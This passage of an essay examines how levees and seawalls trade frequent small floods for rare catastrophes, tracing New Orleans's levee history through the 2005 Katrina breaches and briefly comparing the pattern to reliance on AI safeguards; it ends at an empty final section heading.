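# Hard defences that traded frequent small losses for rare catastrophes: levees, seawalls and AI safeguards

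## How a barrier changes the pattern of losses

Levees, floodwalls, seawalls and breakwaters are hard defences, which are fixed engineered barriers that protect land from water. A levee is an earth bank beside a river or lake. A floodwall is a concrete or steel wall used where there is no room for a bank, a seawall stands along the shore, and a breakwater lies in the sea and weakens waves before they reach land. These barriers prevent a great deal of damage, but their height is limited, and sooner or later a flood exceeds it. The harm from that flood depends on how much people have built behind the barrier, how prepared they are, and how the barrier fails. Geographers have long worried that a good barrier makes the rare flood worse in all three ways, so that a community trades many small floods for an occasional catastrophe.

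AI safeguards raise a similar worry. Developers train, filter, monitor and isolate AI systems to keep them from causing harm. If these measures work day to day, people may give the systems more important jobs, and a rare failure may then do more harm than before. Judging how far the similarity goes takes evidence, which flood researchers have had much longer to collect, and they also have a clearer vocabulary.

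### The terms

Engineers describe the size of a flood by its return period, the average time between floods of at least that size. A 100-year flood has a 1% chance of occurring in any year. Two such floods can occur in successive years, although people often take the phrase to mean that they come at regular intervals. Over 30 years, a house on land that a 100-year flood would cover has about a 26% chance of flooding at least once.

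A barrier's design standard is the size of event that its builders intend it to withstand. In a larger event, water may flow over a barrier that still stands (overtopping), or part of the barrier may collapse and let water pour through the gap (a breach). A breach can also happen well below the design standard if the builders misjudged the soil or the wall.

Exposure means the people, property or activity that a failure would harm. Expected annual loss is the average loss per year, found by multiplying each possible loss by its yearly probability and adding the results. White (1945), in *Human Adjustment to Floods*, describes a procedure for estimating flood losses, taken from a 1939 thesis by James Lampert at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The analyst estimates what floods of various sizes would cost each kind of land use, draws a curve of loss against water height, and estimates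 how often the water will reach each height. The analyst then adds up the losses over the period and works out how much of the total the proposed works would prevent. White distrusted the precision of the answers. Officials had recommended one project because its benefits were 1.08 times its costs and rejected another at 0.75, using data that he thought unreliable beyond the first digit or two.

Tail loss is the loss from rare, very large events, which an average does not show separately. A place that loses $1m every year and a place that loses $1bn once in a thousand years have the same expected annual loss, but only the second faces a single loss that could bankrupt it. Residual risk is the risk that remains with the defence in place, and for a well-built levee nearly all of it comes from rare, very large floods.

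### A town and its levee

Each year, a hypothetical town has a 10% chance of a small flood that does $10m of damage and a 0.5% chance of a large one that does $200m. The small flood adds 0.10 × $10m, or $1m, to the expected annual loss, and the large flood adds 0.005 × $200m, also $1m, for a total of $2m. If the town builds a levee that stops every small flood but has no effect on large ones, the expected annual loss falls to $1m.

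Then people build on the land behind the levee. If exposure grows fivefold and damage grows in proportion, the large flood does $1bn of damage and the expected annual loss rises to $5m.

| Situation | Expected annual loss | Loss in the large flood |
|---|---|---|
| No levee | $2m | $200m |
| Levee, town unchanged | $1m | $200m |
| Levee, exposure 1.5 times as large | $1.5m | $300m |
| Levee, exposure twice as large | $2m | $400m |
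| Levee, exposure five times as large | $5m | $1bn |

The town that grows by half loses less in an average year than it did before the levee, but more in its worst flood.

The general condition is short. Call the yearly probability and the damage of the small flood p_small and L_small, those of the large flood p_large and L_large, and the growth in exposure g. Without a levee the town expects to lose p_small × L_small + p_large × L_large each year. With the levee and the growth it expects to lose g × p_large × L_large. The levee and the growth together raise the expected annual loss only if

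g > 1 + (p_small × L_small) / (p_large × L_large)

In this town the fraction equals 1, so exposure has to more than double before average losses exceed their old level. The threshold could be very different elsewhere. If small floods cost a town $4m a year and large ones $1m, exposure would have to grow to more than five times its old level. If small floods cost only $200,000 a year against the same $1m, growth of a little over a fifth would be enough. Any growth in exposure raises the tail loss, so it is much easier to establish that levees lead to larger catastrophes than that they lead to larger average losses. Evidence for the first claim is not enough to establish the second.

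The example assumes that the levee doesn't change the damage from the large flood. Real levees can reduce or increase that damage. A levee that stands while water runs over the top may still keep out much of the flood. One that breaches can make the damage worse because, as Kousky and Zeckhauser (2006) explain in *JARring Actions That Fuel the Floods*, confining water puts it under greater pressure, and a large volume then covers the land very fast. If a breach made the large flood 50% more destructive, the town's threshold would drop from 2 to about 1.33, and its worst loss would rise to $300m even if no new houses were built.

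Levees also increase flood risk for other people, because they narrow the river and raise flood heights beside the levee and upstream. White described how neighbouring districts along the Illinois and Yazoo rivers built levees in competition, which raised flood crests several feet above what anyone had planned for and cancelled part of each district's benefit.

### How the idea took shape

The geographer Gilbert White wrote that "flood losses are largely acts of man" in *Human Adjustment to Floods*, his doctoral dissertation at the University of Chicago. It is the dissertation's most famous line. White objected that American officials considered little beyond whether to build protection, when people had at least eight ways of living with floods, including raising the land, altering buildings, planning evacuations, buying insurance and keeping some uses off the flood plain.

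Later writers, including the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers in a pamphlet on his influence, often credit White with showing that flood-control structures can increase damage when people develop land they suppose to be safe. But in his 1945 text, White wrote that levees apparently cause no major changes in how cities use land. He listed New Orleans, where people went about their business behind a levee with the river high above the streets, among his examples of a wise adjustment. He did suggest, on what he called "meager evidence", that protection might increase average annual losses, but he was referring to reservoirs and channel works in places where nobody also controlled land use.

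He objected to levees for a different reason. When a flood larger than the design flood overtops a levee, he wrote, the maximum loss occurs, whereas the loss is still only partial when a flood exceeds the capacity of reservoirs, diversions or channel works. He also saw that the federal government tacitly encouraged people to move further onto the flood plain by paying for most flood protection without requiring limits on building in return.

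White later led a team of six at Chicago that used aerial photographs and counts of buildings to measure how cities were spreading over flood plains. *The Rush to Build Below the Flood Marks*, an article in *Resources*, reported the results alongside the $4 billion spent on reducing flood danger in the 21 years after 1936. The term "levee effect" comes from the same school of research. *Reconstruction of New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina* (Kates, Colten and colleagues, 2007) cites a 1962 Chicago study by Ian Burton for the idea that levees bring additional development, which leads to much larger losses when a flood finally overtops them.

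Hurricane Katrina, which flooded about 80% of New Orleans in August 2005, brought the idea to a wider public. Burby (2006), in *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy*, argued that the federal government had substantially increased the potential for catastrophic property damage and economic loss by trying to make hazardous areas safer. He called this the safe development paradox. He also described a "local government paradox", in which local officials pay too little attention to limiting vulnerability even though their own residents bear most of the suffering in a disaster. Burby thought better local planning could reduce the losses, and he proposed that federal flood insurance cover whole communities instead of individuals.

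Burby's paradox and the levee effect, as Kates and colleagues describe it, concern the potential for catastrophe, the tail of the loss distribution, whereas White's suggestion about reservoirs concerned average losses. Kates and colleagues restate Burby's paradox simply as "increased losses", which could mean either.

Kates and colleagues treat the levee effect as part of a broader proposition. They argue that, over the long term, societies reduce the harm from fairly frequent events, with return periods of up to about 100 years, and in doing so may increase their vulnerability to rarer ones. The evidence for reduced harm is stronger for lives than for property. Long-run studies found falling death rates from drought in the United States and Africa, tropical cyclones in Bangladesh, and floods and hurricanes in the United States, while total property damage has risen with population and wealth.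 They concede that a very rare event may be catastrophic simply because of its size, so blaming the defence requires identifying how it made the loss worse.

One mechanism comes from forestry. When crews prevent forest fires or put them out quickly, combustible material builds up, and a fire that escapes them has more to burn. Houses can similarly build up behind a levee, but unlike wood in a forest, each one is there because somebody chose to build it and, usually, somebody else permitted it, so a town can build the levee and refuse the permits.

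### Growth that would have come anyway

The effect of a levee on a town that has grown fivefold behind it depends on how much the town would have grown without it. Suppose the town's exposure would have tripled anyway because the region was booming. Without a levee, the tripled town would expect to lose $6m a year and would lose $600m in the large flood. If the levee adds nothing to the growth, the expected loss is $3m a year and the worst loss is still $600m, so the levee has only reduced losses. If the levee raises growth from threefold to fivefold, the expected loss is $5m a year, still below $6m, but the worst loss is $1bn, which is $400m more than without the levee.

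The g in the condition above should therefore be the growth with the levee divided by the growth without it. White similarly wrote that a sound appraisal allows for changes in land use that have causes other than floods. On the trends of his day, one could expect growth to continue in the business districts of Los Angeles and Detroit, but not in struggling coal towns in the northern Appalachians. Counting the buildings behind a levee before and after its construction therefore shows very little about how much growth the levee caused. Researchers need to compare protected places with similar unprotected ones, and even then they have to ask whether governments built levees where they already expected growth.

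An account that omits the value of using the land makes almost any levee look bad. White counted more productive use of protected land as a benefit alongside the losses prevented. His examples included the drained farmland of the lower Mississippi and the Sacramento valley, and the business districts that expanded in Ohio's Miami Valley after the flood of 1913. In the worked example, the levee and the fivefold growth raise the town's expected annual loss by $3m, from $2m to $5m. The town still gains on average if, after paying for the levee, the new homes and firms are worth over $3m a year more than they would have been elsewhere. White wanted to measure the national gain, and he warned that land prices are a poor guide to it because speculators buy ahead of the levee. Kousky and Zeckhauser, who are mostly critical of flood-control structures, agree that some are good investments where they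 protect unusually valuable assets, and give the floodwall at St. Louis as an example.

A barrier that saves money on average can still ruin a town, because the savings arrive a little at a time and the town may have to find the $1bn all at once.

### What people forget

Before the levee, the example town had a 10.5% chance of a flood each year. The chance of going 30 years without one was 0.895^30, or about 4%, so nearly everyone who had lived there for a generation had seen a flood, probably more than once. The levee stops all but the large flood, which has a 0.5% chance each year, and this raises the chance of 30 years without a flood to 0.995^30, or about 86%.

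Experience of that kind reduces flood losses. White compared two storekeepers with similar shops at the same elevation in an Ohio River town during the flood of 1936. One used his delivery trucks to move his stock to higher ground within six hours of the forecast, which cost him $200 plus redecoration. The other piled his goods on cases and platforms, but the river rose several feet higher than he had allowed for and he lost $3,000 worth. A steel plant near Wheeling, still waiting for its levees, had marked the height of each division above low water and planned how to hoist its machinery clear. Its managers estimated that these measures would prevent more than half of their losses in a large flood. White believed that emergency measures could cut average annual losses by at least 15% in most urban areas and by as much as 50% in favourable ones. These figures assume decent forecasts and describe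 average losses, so the saving in an extreme flood might well be smaller. Still, if experience had been reducing the example town's damage in its large flood by a third, losing that experience would raise the damage from $200m to $300m.

A barrier that stops frequent losses gives people the chance to forget the danger, but they can still prepare for it. In 1928 a hurricane drove Lake Okeechobee over the surrounding Florida farmland, killing many people. The government then authorised levees, and local Red Cross chapters planned for another flood. They drew up timetables for moving about 20,000 people out by train, assigned the jobs, and arranged to revise the plan regularly. They intended the plan to cover the years of construction and to remain afterwards as an added precaution. When White wrote, the plan was still ready, though nobody had needed it.

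Builders also lose experience. Kousky and Zeckhauser point out that defences against rare events are especially prone to bad design, because engineers seldom see the extreme conditions they are designing for. They are also especially prone to dishonest construction, because decades may pass before a flood tests the levee, and by then the contractor is long gone. If the same fault runs along a whole line of wall, a single storm can break it in several places at once, which is a correlated failure (many parts failing together from a shared cause).

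### Four questions for any defence

The cases that follow range from flood defences to AI safeguards, but the same questions apply to each.

1. Did the defence stop routine harm? The record of ordinary years answers this, and whatever the defence saved in those years still counts after it fails.

2. Did more come to depend on it? Growth counts against the defence only to the extent that there would have been less of it otherwise, and the value people got from the growth belongs in the same account.

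3. Did people become less alert or practised? A long quiet spell does not prove that they did. Lapsed drills, dropped insurance, missing evacuation plans and what people actually did on the day are better evidence.

4. Did it fail abruptly and everywhere at once? Water that creeps over a standing wall leaves some time to get out, and one breach in a long line may leave dry ground to go to. Several breaches within a few hours can take away both.

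## New Orleans before 2005: levees and the city behind them

French colonists founded New Orleans in 1718 beside the Mississippi, on a ridge of silt that the river's floods had built up. Behind the ridge, the land sloped down through swamp to Lake Pontchartrain, a shallow tidal basin of about 640 square miles that connects with the Gulf of Mexico. The city could flood from either the river or the lake.

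By 1728 every landowner on the river had to build a levee along his own frontage. The job later passed to the state and eventually to the federal government. Later builders set the height at one foot above the last high water, which would stop a repeat of that flood but took no account of how often a larger one might come. Kates and colleagues, who counted 27 major river and hurricane disasters in the city's 288 years, blame this practice for a succession of failures, each in a storm more severe than the last. The poor lived on the lowest ground, and when levees failed in 1816 and 1849, the water drove many of them from their homes for up to a month.

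In 1927, as a great flood came down the Mississippi, state and federal authorities dynamited a levee downriver to spare New Orleans, flooding St. Bernard Parish (the equivalent of a county). Higher levees and two floodways that divert high water then seemed to make the city safer from the river, but they did not protect it from hurricanes, which push seawater into Lake Pontchartrain.

### Draining the swamp

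By about 1900 builders had used up the dry land on the ridges. A. Baldwin Wood, a city engineer, invented a pump that could move large volumes of swamp water quickly, and the city began to spread north. *The Problems of Containment and the Promise of Planning* (Burby, Nelson and Sanchez) describes a succession of drainage projects, pumps for rainwater and levees against the lake. In the 1920s the state legislature authorised the Orleans Levee Board to build a stepped barrier 5.5 miles long, 3,000 feet out into the lake, and to fill in the water behind it for new subdivisions, which would themselves need protection from the lake.

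Drainage also lowered the ground. According to Places Journal's *Delta Urbanism and New Orleans*, levees kept out the river's fresh water and silt while pumps took water from the soil. Organic matter in the dried soil then rotted, fine particles settled into the gaps, and the surface sank by millimetres or centimetres a year. By 1935 about 30% of the built-up land lay below sea level. Early in the century the vast majority of the city's 300,000 people lived above sea level, but in 1960, when the population peaked at 627,525, only 48% did.

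As the ground sank, a reasonable decision about where to put the pumps became a serious weakness. In the 1890s engineers built the pumping stations at what was then the back edge of the city, where rainwater collected. The pumps lifted the water into open channels, called outfall canals, which carried it to the lake. Houses later filled the drained land beyond the stations, and the ground sank until the canals ran higher than the rooftops, between levees and eventually floodwalls. The canals were also open to the lake, so a storm surge could run up them into the middle of the city. Engineers in Jefferson Parish and eastern New Orleans put the pumps at the lake's edge instead when they designed their systems in the 1950s and 1960s.

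The Army Corps of Engineers' *Data for Testifying Officers on FY 1978 Civil Works Budget* (1977), a briefing for officials defending the budget before Congress, describes the floods that soon hit the new lakefront. In 1947 a hurricane raised the lake to only about five feet above sea level, yet water overtopped the New Orleans seawall and an embankment in Jefferson Parish and flooded about nine square miles of housing. In 1956 another hurricane overtopped the seawall and flooded about 2.5 square miles.

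### Betsy and the 1965 project

In September 1965, Hurricane Betsy flooded the built-up Lower Ninth Ward and most of eastern New Orleans, which was still largely empty. The water was up to ten feet deep, and more than 300,000 people had to leave their homes. The Corps already had a plan, which Congress authorised that October in the Flood Control Act of 1965 as the Lake Pontchartrain and Vicinity Hurricane Protection Project. The federal government was to pay 70% of the cost, and state and local bodies 30%.

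This time the Corps designed for a hypothetical storm rather than adding a foot to the last flood. It worked with the U.S. Weather Bureau to define a "standard project hurricane", the most severe combination of weather conditions that it considered reasonably characteristic of the Louisiana coast. *Cost, Schedule, And Performance Problems Of The Lake Pontchartrain And Vicinity, Louisiana* (1976), a review by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), gives the storm's return period as 200 to 300 years, which means a roughly 10 to 14% chance of at least one such storm in 30 years. GAO's *Army Corps of Engineers* (2005), testimony to a Senate committee, describes it as roughly equal to a fast-moving Category 3 storm on the five-step hurricane scale introduced later. The last storm still influenced the design, since the Corps had to raise its planned levees after Betsy.

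The plan was to keep the surge out of the lake with gated barriers across its two natural passes to the Gulf, the Rigolets and Chef Menteur. The levees along the lakefront would then need to be only 9.3 to 13.5 feet high. The Corps rejected a "high-level plan" with levees of 16 to 18.5 feet and no barriers. It expected that plan to cost about one and a half times as much and take longer, and it did not calculate a benefit–cost ratio for it.

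The first parts of the system worked. Hurricane Camille in August 1969 caused almost the same flood conditions around New Orleans as Betsy had, but the new levees and floodwalls along the Inner Harbor Navigation Canal, also called the Industrial Canal, kept the damage slight. The Corps estimated that they had prevented $91m of damage, when it had spent about $14m on the whole project. Even if this estimate of its own work was several times too high, the project had paid for itself in one storm.

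The rest went slowly. By 1976 the Corps had moved its completion date from 1978 to 1991, and GAO thought 1993 more likely. The Corps received more money than it could spend, so funding was not the obstacle. Levee builders add earth in layers and let each one settle, and on this soft ground the wait between layers averaged more than three years instead of the one year the Corps had planned. The Corps was also late with its designs, and local bodies withheld land. In April 1971 the Corps asked the Orleans Levee District for the land it needed at Chef Menteur. The district offered land for other parts of the project, which it thought more urgent, and by November 1975 the Corps still did not have the Chef Menteur land.

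Environmental groups feared that the barriers would damage the lake, and in December 1977 a federal judge stopped work on them until the Corps prepared a new environmental statement. While preparing it, the Corps discovered that its cost estimates were badly out of date, because it had adjusted old figures for inflation each year. The Corps's *Data for Testifying Officers on FY 1985 Civil Works Budget* (1983) records a request to add $256m. By the mid-1980s the Corps had dropped the barriers and recommended the high-level plan. It expected this plan to give the same level of protection, but without the barriers, storm surge would enter the lake and press against every levee and canal bank along the shore. In November 2005 the Corps told GAO that it was too soon to say whether the change had contributed to that year's breaches.

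The outfall canals were among the weak points. In 1976 the Corps told GAO that the project could not be completely effective against the design hurricane without further work on them. Once the lakefront levees were higher, the old pumps could not fully cope with lifting floodwater over them. The Corps could build new pumping stations at the lakefront or raise the canal banks from the old stations to the lake, for $17m to $60m and with approval from Congress. Federal officials also proposed gates at the canal mouths, which local authorities resisted because closing them would make it harder to pump rain out of the city. The city ended up with floodwalls along the canals. They were complete by 2005, when several breached.

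By then the Corps expected to finish the whole project in 2015, fifty years after Congress authorised it, at a cost of $738m instead of $85m, though inflation accounts for much of the increase. Work in the four parishes was between 60% and 90% complete. Several levees had settled and needed raising to their design height, but this time money was short, as annual federal appropriations had fallen from $15–20m in the late 1990s to $5–7m. People had lived behind an unfinished system for forty years. In its 1977 budget paper, the Corps had warned that the design hurricane would overtop all the existing works by several feet, leave water as much as 16 feet deep in developed areas, and put the pumps out of action for a long time.

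### What the Corps said it was protecting

Later writers have used figures from the 1976 audit to argue that the project was designed to promote building on dangerous land. In its initial studies, the Corps valued the protection of about 502,000 acres of developed and developable land at $53.2m a year. Only 21% of the property it expected to protect already existed, and the other 79% was future development. Burby and colleagues cite the audit as evidence that 79% of the benefits would come from new development "that would be made possible by the project".

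The audit doesn't support this. The 79% is a share of the property, which may differ from the share of the benefits. More importantly, GAO wrote in the next sentence that, outside St. Charles Parish, "future developments were considered inevitable" whether or not the project went ahead. The Corps was claiming that most of the property the project would protect did not exist yet, and that nearly all of it would be built anyway.

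If a house would be built with or without the levee, all the flood damage the levee prevents there counts as a benefit. If the house is built only because of the levee, there would otherwise have been no damage to prevent, and the only benefit is whatever the owner gains by building there instead of elsewhere. An agency that wanted a high benefit–cost ratio therefore had a reason to call growth inevitable. GAO reported the Corps's judgement without testing it, and said it had not reviewed whether the project's ratio of about 13 to 1 was reasonable.

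The Corps's budget papers list flood damage prevented as "inundation reduction" and the gain from using land more intensively as "intensification".

| Corps estimate | Intensification benefits per year | Total benefits per year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| When construction funding began, fiscal year 1967 | $0.34m | $51.7m | 0.7% |
| January 1977 | $7.5m | $211.7m | 3.6% |
| Last estimate before the 1983 revision | $15.1m | $356.3m | 4.2% |
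| September 1983 | $0 | $196.3m | 0% |

In the 1983 paper the Army Corps of Engineers cut the figure to zero because it saw "little evidence" of significant benefits of this kind. Its main reason was that no land in the New Orleans area had an appreciably lower risk of hurricane flooding, so the levees could not have drawn people who wanted new houses away from safer sites.

That finding is weaker than it looks because it assumes that the growth had to happen around New Orleans, although some households and firms could have built more densely on the old ridges or gone to another city. It also concerns benefits rather than the amount of building, and a levee can bring extra building to a place without adding much to the value of the land.

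Other evidence in the files of the Army Corps of Engineers suggests that the levees were also expected to open new land to development. The proposed St. Charles levee was justified almost entirely by the increase in land value from turning about 25,000 acres of open marsh into urban land. Environmentalists' opposition and a state law protecting two bayous stalled it. The 1977 paper puts intensification at about 3% of benefits, but in its environmental summary the Corps wrote that the project "will induce the conversion of marsh and swamplands" to urban use and would hasten urbanisation. The project's terms required local bodies to provide the drainage and pumps for "reclamation and development" of the protected area. Of the 151,580 acres due to receive essentially complete protection, 45,640 were urban and 94,970 were open land, woodland, swamp or marsh. The Sierra Club's local chapter wanted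 the Corps to protect existing settlement without encouraging intensive development on the flood plain.

These statements are compatible if "hasten" is taken literally. The Corps could call the growth inevitable and still expect its levees to speed it up.

The growth was fast. By the more recent estimate that GAO reported in 1976, existing development made up two-thirds of the property to be protected. The Corps had by then spent less than a quarter of the project's estimated cost, so people were building well before the protection was complete. The timing doesn't show whether they would have come anyway or were counting on the levees that Congress had promised.

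### Who moved and who stayed

The new levees doubled the protected area, according to Kates and colleagues. In the 1970s developers filled much of eastern New Orleans with subdivisions. Almost all the houses were built at ground level, so even shallow water would enter them.

Burby and colleagues identify three kinds of federal help that made this expansion financially feasible. The federal government paid 90% of the cost of Interstate 10, which linked the area to downtown, and the Corps took on the levees. In 1968 Congress created federal flood insurance, which shifted part of the risk from homeowners to a national programme. The levees and the insurance reinforced each other. Corps officials told GAO that the levee project had already lowered the cost of flood insurance, and cheaper insurance protects families from ruin but also makes low ground cheaper to live on. GAO gave no figure for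 the saving, so we can't tell from its audit how many houses were built because of it.

New Orleans's population fell by 23% between 1960 and 2000, a net loss of 143,000 people, mostly middle-class white residents who left for neighbouring parishes or beyond. Within the city, another 121,000 people moved from older, higher neighbourhoods to low-lying subdivisions east of City Park and in New Orleans East. Many of them were middle-class Black families attracted by larger lots and modern houses, and the area also had many apartments that accepted government rent vouchers. They moved for social and economic reasons and, according to Places Journal, unknowingly increased their exposure to flooding.

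Kates and colleagues instead write that people with means moved to the suburbs, while the poor remained in the core of the city, generally on low ground. Both accounts can be true of different neighbourhoods, but the poor were not the only people living on low ground in New Orleans, because many middle-class families had moved there from higher parts of the city.

By the end of the century 62% of New Orleanians lived below sea level, up from 52% in 1960. If both figures refer to the city proper, the number of people below sea level fell slightly, from about 326,000 to about 300,000, because the city's population had shrunk. The increase in the number of people at risk would then have been mainly in the suburbs outside the city limits. Even with fewer people, the city could have had more and costlier houses at risk.

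### How much of the growth the levees caused

None of these accounts compares New Orleans with a similar city that went without the project, so they don't directly measure how much of the growth the levees caused. The effect also depends on which defences are counted. Without the pumps and the older levees, hardly anyone could have lived in the drained swamp, so flood control as a whole accounts for nearly all of the lakeside city. But much of that city was already there when Congress acted in 1965. About 321,000 people lived in the lakeside lowlands in 1960, and Jefferson Parish's suburbs were well under way by the 1950s.

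The 79% figure gives a rough range for how much the 1965 project alone increased the property exposed to flooding. If Burby and colleagues are right, property would have stayed at 21 units without the project and grown to 100 with it, so the project multiplied exposure nearly five times. If the Corps is right, property would have reached about 100 either way, and the project added almost no exposure. The high estimate is right only if building would have stopped without new levees, which is hard to believe in a region already short of land and spreading into the swamp. The low estimate is right only if builders, buyers and lenders would have gone into eastern New Orleans just as readily after Betsy flooded it, with no prospect of protection, and the Corps's own environmental summary contradicts that.

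Sometimes development, or the hope of it, also determined where the levees went. In 1967 the Corps moved the planned Chef Menteur barrier to take in another 1,533 acres, which GAO described as newly developed residential property. It also extended the Chalmette levees, southeast of the city, at the request of local groups, adding about 18,800 acres to the protected area.

Local governments could have refused to allow the building. Miami had a similar shortage of dry land, and Dade County adopted a boundary on urban growth in 1975, while the Florida legislature passed laws to protect wetlands and flood-prone land. Burby and colleagues found lower disaster losses in metropolitan counties whose states required local hazard planning. But their loss data leave out flood damage to homes, so the comparison cannot show how much a levee adds to flood losses.

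The evidence supports a multiplier above 1 but probably well below 5. The project very likely led to earlier building and steered some of it into eastern New Orleans. But the claim that it created most of the later growth depends on reading the 79% figure without the sentence that follows it.

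## New Orleans in August 2005: how the levees failed

Hurricane Katrina came ashore at Buras, near the mouth of the Mississippi, at 6:10 a.m. on 29 August 2005. By then water was running into New Orleans. Over the next few hours levees and floodwalls broke all around the city, and several of the walls broke while the water was still below their tops.

### The morning of 29 August

*The New Orleans Hurricane Protection System* (Andersen, Battjes and colleagues, 2007) gives the sequence of events, with approximate times. A panel of the American Society of Civil Engineers wrote it after the Army Corps of Engineers asked the society to review the Corps's own inquiry.

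The surge reached the city from the east first. Before dawn, high water and waves washed over and eroded the levees along the Mississippi River–Gulf Outlet, a shipping channel southeast of the city, and flooded part of St. Bernard Parish. At about 5:00 a floodwall broke on the east bank of the Industrial Canal, and water began entering the Lower Ninth Ward. By 6:30 the surge had topped and broken the levees on the southern edge of New Orleans East. It also rose over the walls of the Industrial Canal. At about 7:45 a second, much larger gap opened in the canal's east bank, and witnesses described a "wall of water" in the Lower Ninth Ward. The flood then spread to Arabi and Chalmette in St. Bernard Parish.

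Meanwhile the surge in Lake Pontchartrain had pushed up the outfall canals. At about 6:30 observers saw a breach in the east wall of the 17th Street Canal. By 9:00 the lake was pouring into the Lakeview neighbourhood through a gap 450 feet long. A wall on each bank of the London Avenue Canal broke between 6:00 and 8:00. The lake did not peak at the canal mouths until about 9:30.

| Place | Time | Water when it failed | How it failed |
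|---|---|---|---|
| Mississippi River–Gulf Outlet levees | Before dawn | Over the top | Erosion |
| Industrial Canal, east bank, north | About 5:00 | Below the top | Wall slid |
| New Orleans East, southern levees | By 6:30 | Over the top | Erosion |
| 17th Street Canal | From about 6:30 | About 5 feet below the top | Wall slid |
| London Avenue Canal, south | 6:00 to 7:00 | About 5 feet below the top | Seepage washed out sand |
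| Industrial Canal, east bank, south | About 7:45 | Over the top | Erosion behind the wall |
| London Avenue Canal, north | 7:00 to 8:00 | Below the top | Wall slid, with seepage |

Four walls therefore failed before any water came over them. The panel adds that the water at the 17th Street breach and the southern London Avenue breach was also well below the level the designers had allowed for.

### How a wall slides

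All four were I-walls. An I-wall is a concrete wall on a row of steel sheets driven into the top of an earth levee. Raising an earth levee usually requires widening its base, and in most of urban New Orleans the houses stood right up against the levee. The Corps would have had to buy and demolish them, so it often put an I-wall on top instead. A T-wall, which has a flat base resting on deep piles, is sturdier but costs much more.

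The 17th Street wall stood on a layer of marsh soil, with very soft clay underneath. It failed in four steps.

1. The rising canal pushed on the wall, and the wall leaned away from the water.
2. A gap opened between the wall and the soil on the canal side, and water filled it.
3. The water in the gap pressed on the buried part of the wall as well. The soil on the canal side, which had been helping to hold the levee in place, no longer did so.
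4. The soil on the land side had to resist the whole push. The soft clay gave way, and the wall and the part of the levee behind it slid towards the houses.

Engineers measure the margin against such a slide by the factor of safety, the resistance of the soil divided by the force pushing on it. A levee with a factor below 1 fails. The designers of the 17th Street wall aimed for 1.3, which falls to 1 if the resistance drops by about 23%. The Corps's current guidance calls for at least 1.4 to 1.5.

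The designers made two errors of about that size or larger. First, they took the clay's strength to be 0.19 tons per square foot, but samples from nearest the breach averaged 0.13, or 32% less. They pooled samples from 8,000 feet of levee, although the soil varied along it, and drew their design line so that twice as many measurements fell on the weak side as on the strong side. All the samples came from under the centre of the levee, where its weight had squeezed the clay and made it stronger than the clay at the edge. Second, they ignored the gap, which lowers the factor by about 30%.

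If each error had applied in full, a wall designed for a safety factor of 1.5 would have barely survived either one alone, with a factor of about 1.02 for the weak soil or 1.05 for the gap. Both together would have brought down even a wall designed for a factor of 2. These figures overstate the damage, because the soil was not equally weak all along the sliding surface. In the fuller calculation that Andersen and colleagues report, the factor fell from 1.21 to 1.0 as the water in the canal rose.

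At the southern breach on London Avenue, the marsh soil lay over sand, which water passes through easily. As the canal rose, water seeped through the sand under the levee and pushed up on the marsh layer. When the pressure exceeded the weight of the marsh and topsoil, the ground lifted and cracked. Water rushed up through the cracks, carrying sand, and dug a hole back under the levee until the wall collapsed. The sand half buried cars and houses in the streets nearby. Engineers had understood this kind of failure for decades, and a deeper row of steel sheets or a line of relief wells would have guarded against it. The designers studied seepage but left the marsh layer out of their flow diagrams.

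The northern breach on London Avenue is the clearest case of damage from the gap. In later analyses, the factor of safety there was about 2.0 without a gap and about 1.0 with one. A designer who had not thought of the gap could have believed the wall was twice as strong as it needed to be.

### Water over the top

Most of the roughly 50 breaches happened because water poured over a levee or wall, ran down the land side and eroded it. On the Industrial Canal, the water peaked about 1.7 feet above the tops of the I-walls. The falling water cut a deep trench behind them and removed the soil that held up their steel sheets.

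The Industrial Canal's walls stood more than two feet lower than their designers intended, mostly because the ground had sunk in the 35 years since construction. At their intended height, they would have stood just above the water level, not counting waves. Waves would have thrown some water over, but continuous overflow seems unlikely. The canal was therefore overtopped partly because its walls had not been kept at their design height. The outfall canal walls were also one to two feet too low, because their builders measured from the wrong reference level.

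Water can flow over a levee without breaching it. Near the Paris Road Bridge in New Orleans East, the surge ran over an earth levee and did relatively little damage. Levees of well-packed clay with good grass cover survived best. Levees with a lot of sand and silt, and those built by pumping wet soil into place, fared worst, and some of them disappeared completely. The Corps had not armoured any of these levees against water running over the top, and the engineering panel called the consequences of that choice catastrophic.

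If a levee stays intact, water spills over it only while the surge is higher than its top. The amount that enters through a breach depends on how deep the hole is and how long it stays open.

### One gap in a ring

The 17th Street breach took up about 0.03% of the 284 miles of federal levees and floodwalls around the area. Once it opened, the rest of the line could not protect Lakeview, because a levee ring keeps water out only if all of it holds. If a ring has 100 one-mile reaches and a storm gives each an independent 1% chance of breaking, there is a 63% chance that at least one breaks. Real reaches share soils, designers and assumptions, so 63% is too high, but several are more likely to break together. Four I-walls failed within about three hours after gaps opened between the walls and the soil, which their designers had not considered.

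No one was responsible for finding the weakest stretch of the levees. The Independent Levee Investigation Team (2006) quotes a US House committee, which found that local boards looked after only their own sections and that apparently no public body oversaw the whole system.

The floodwalls held on the Orleans Canal, which runs between the other two outfall canals, although the Corps had built the walls on all three to the same standards. About 100 feet of old wall there was much lower than the new walls and acted as an accidental spillway. Surge flowed over it into the City Park neighbourhood, so the water in the canal never rose high enough to test the rest.

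New Orleans filled because most of it lies lower than the lake. The lake began to fall after peaking at 9:30, but water kept flowing through the broken walls until the level in the city matched that outside. Filling the city barely lowered the lake because it is so large and open to the Gulf. By 1 September water covered more than 80% of the metropolitan area and stood over ten feet deep in parts of Lakeview, Gentilly, New Orleans East and the Lower Ninth Ward. Only eight of the city's 73 neighbourhoods stayed dry. Andersen and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of the flooding to breaches and the rest to overtopping and rain, which exceeded 12 inches in places.

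Because New Orleans is low-lying, the floodwater had to be pumped out, and engineers had designed the pumping stations only for rainstorms. Nearly all the operators in Jefferson and St. Bernard parishes had evacuated because the station buildings could not withstand a hurricane. The storm cut the electricity, and the flood then submerged many of the machines. The stations that ran had about 16% of the region's pumping capacity and were outside the worst-flooded areas. More pumping would not have emptied the city, because the pumps discharged into the broken canals and the water would have flowed back in. In Jefferson Parish, canal water ran backwards through idle pumps into the streets.

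### What the inquiries found

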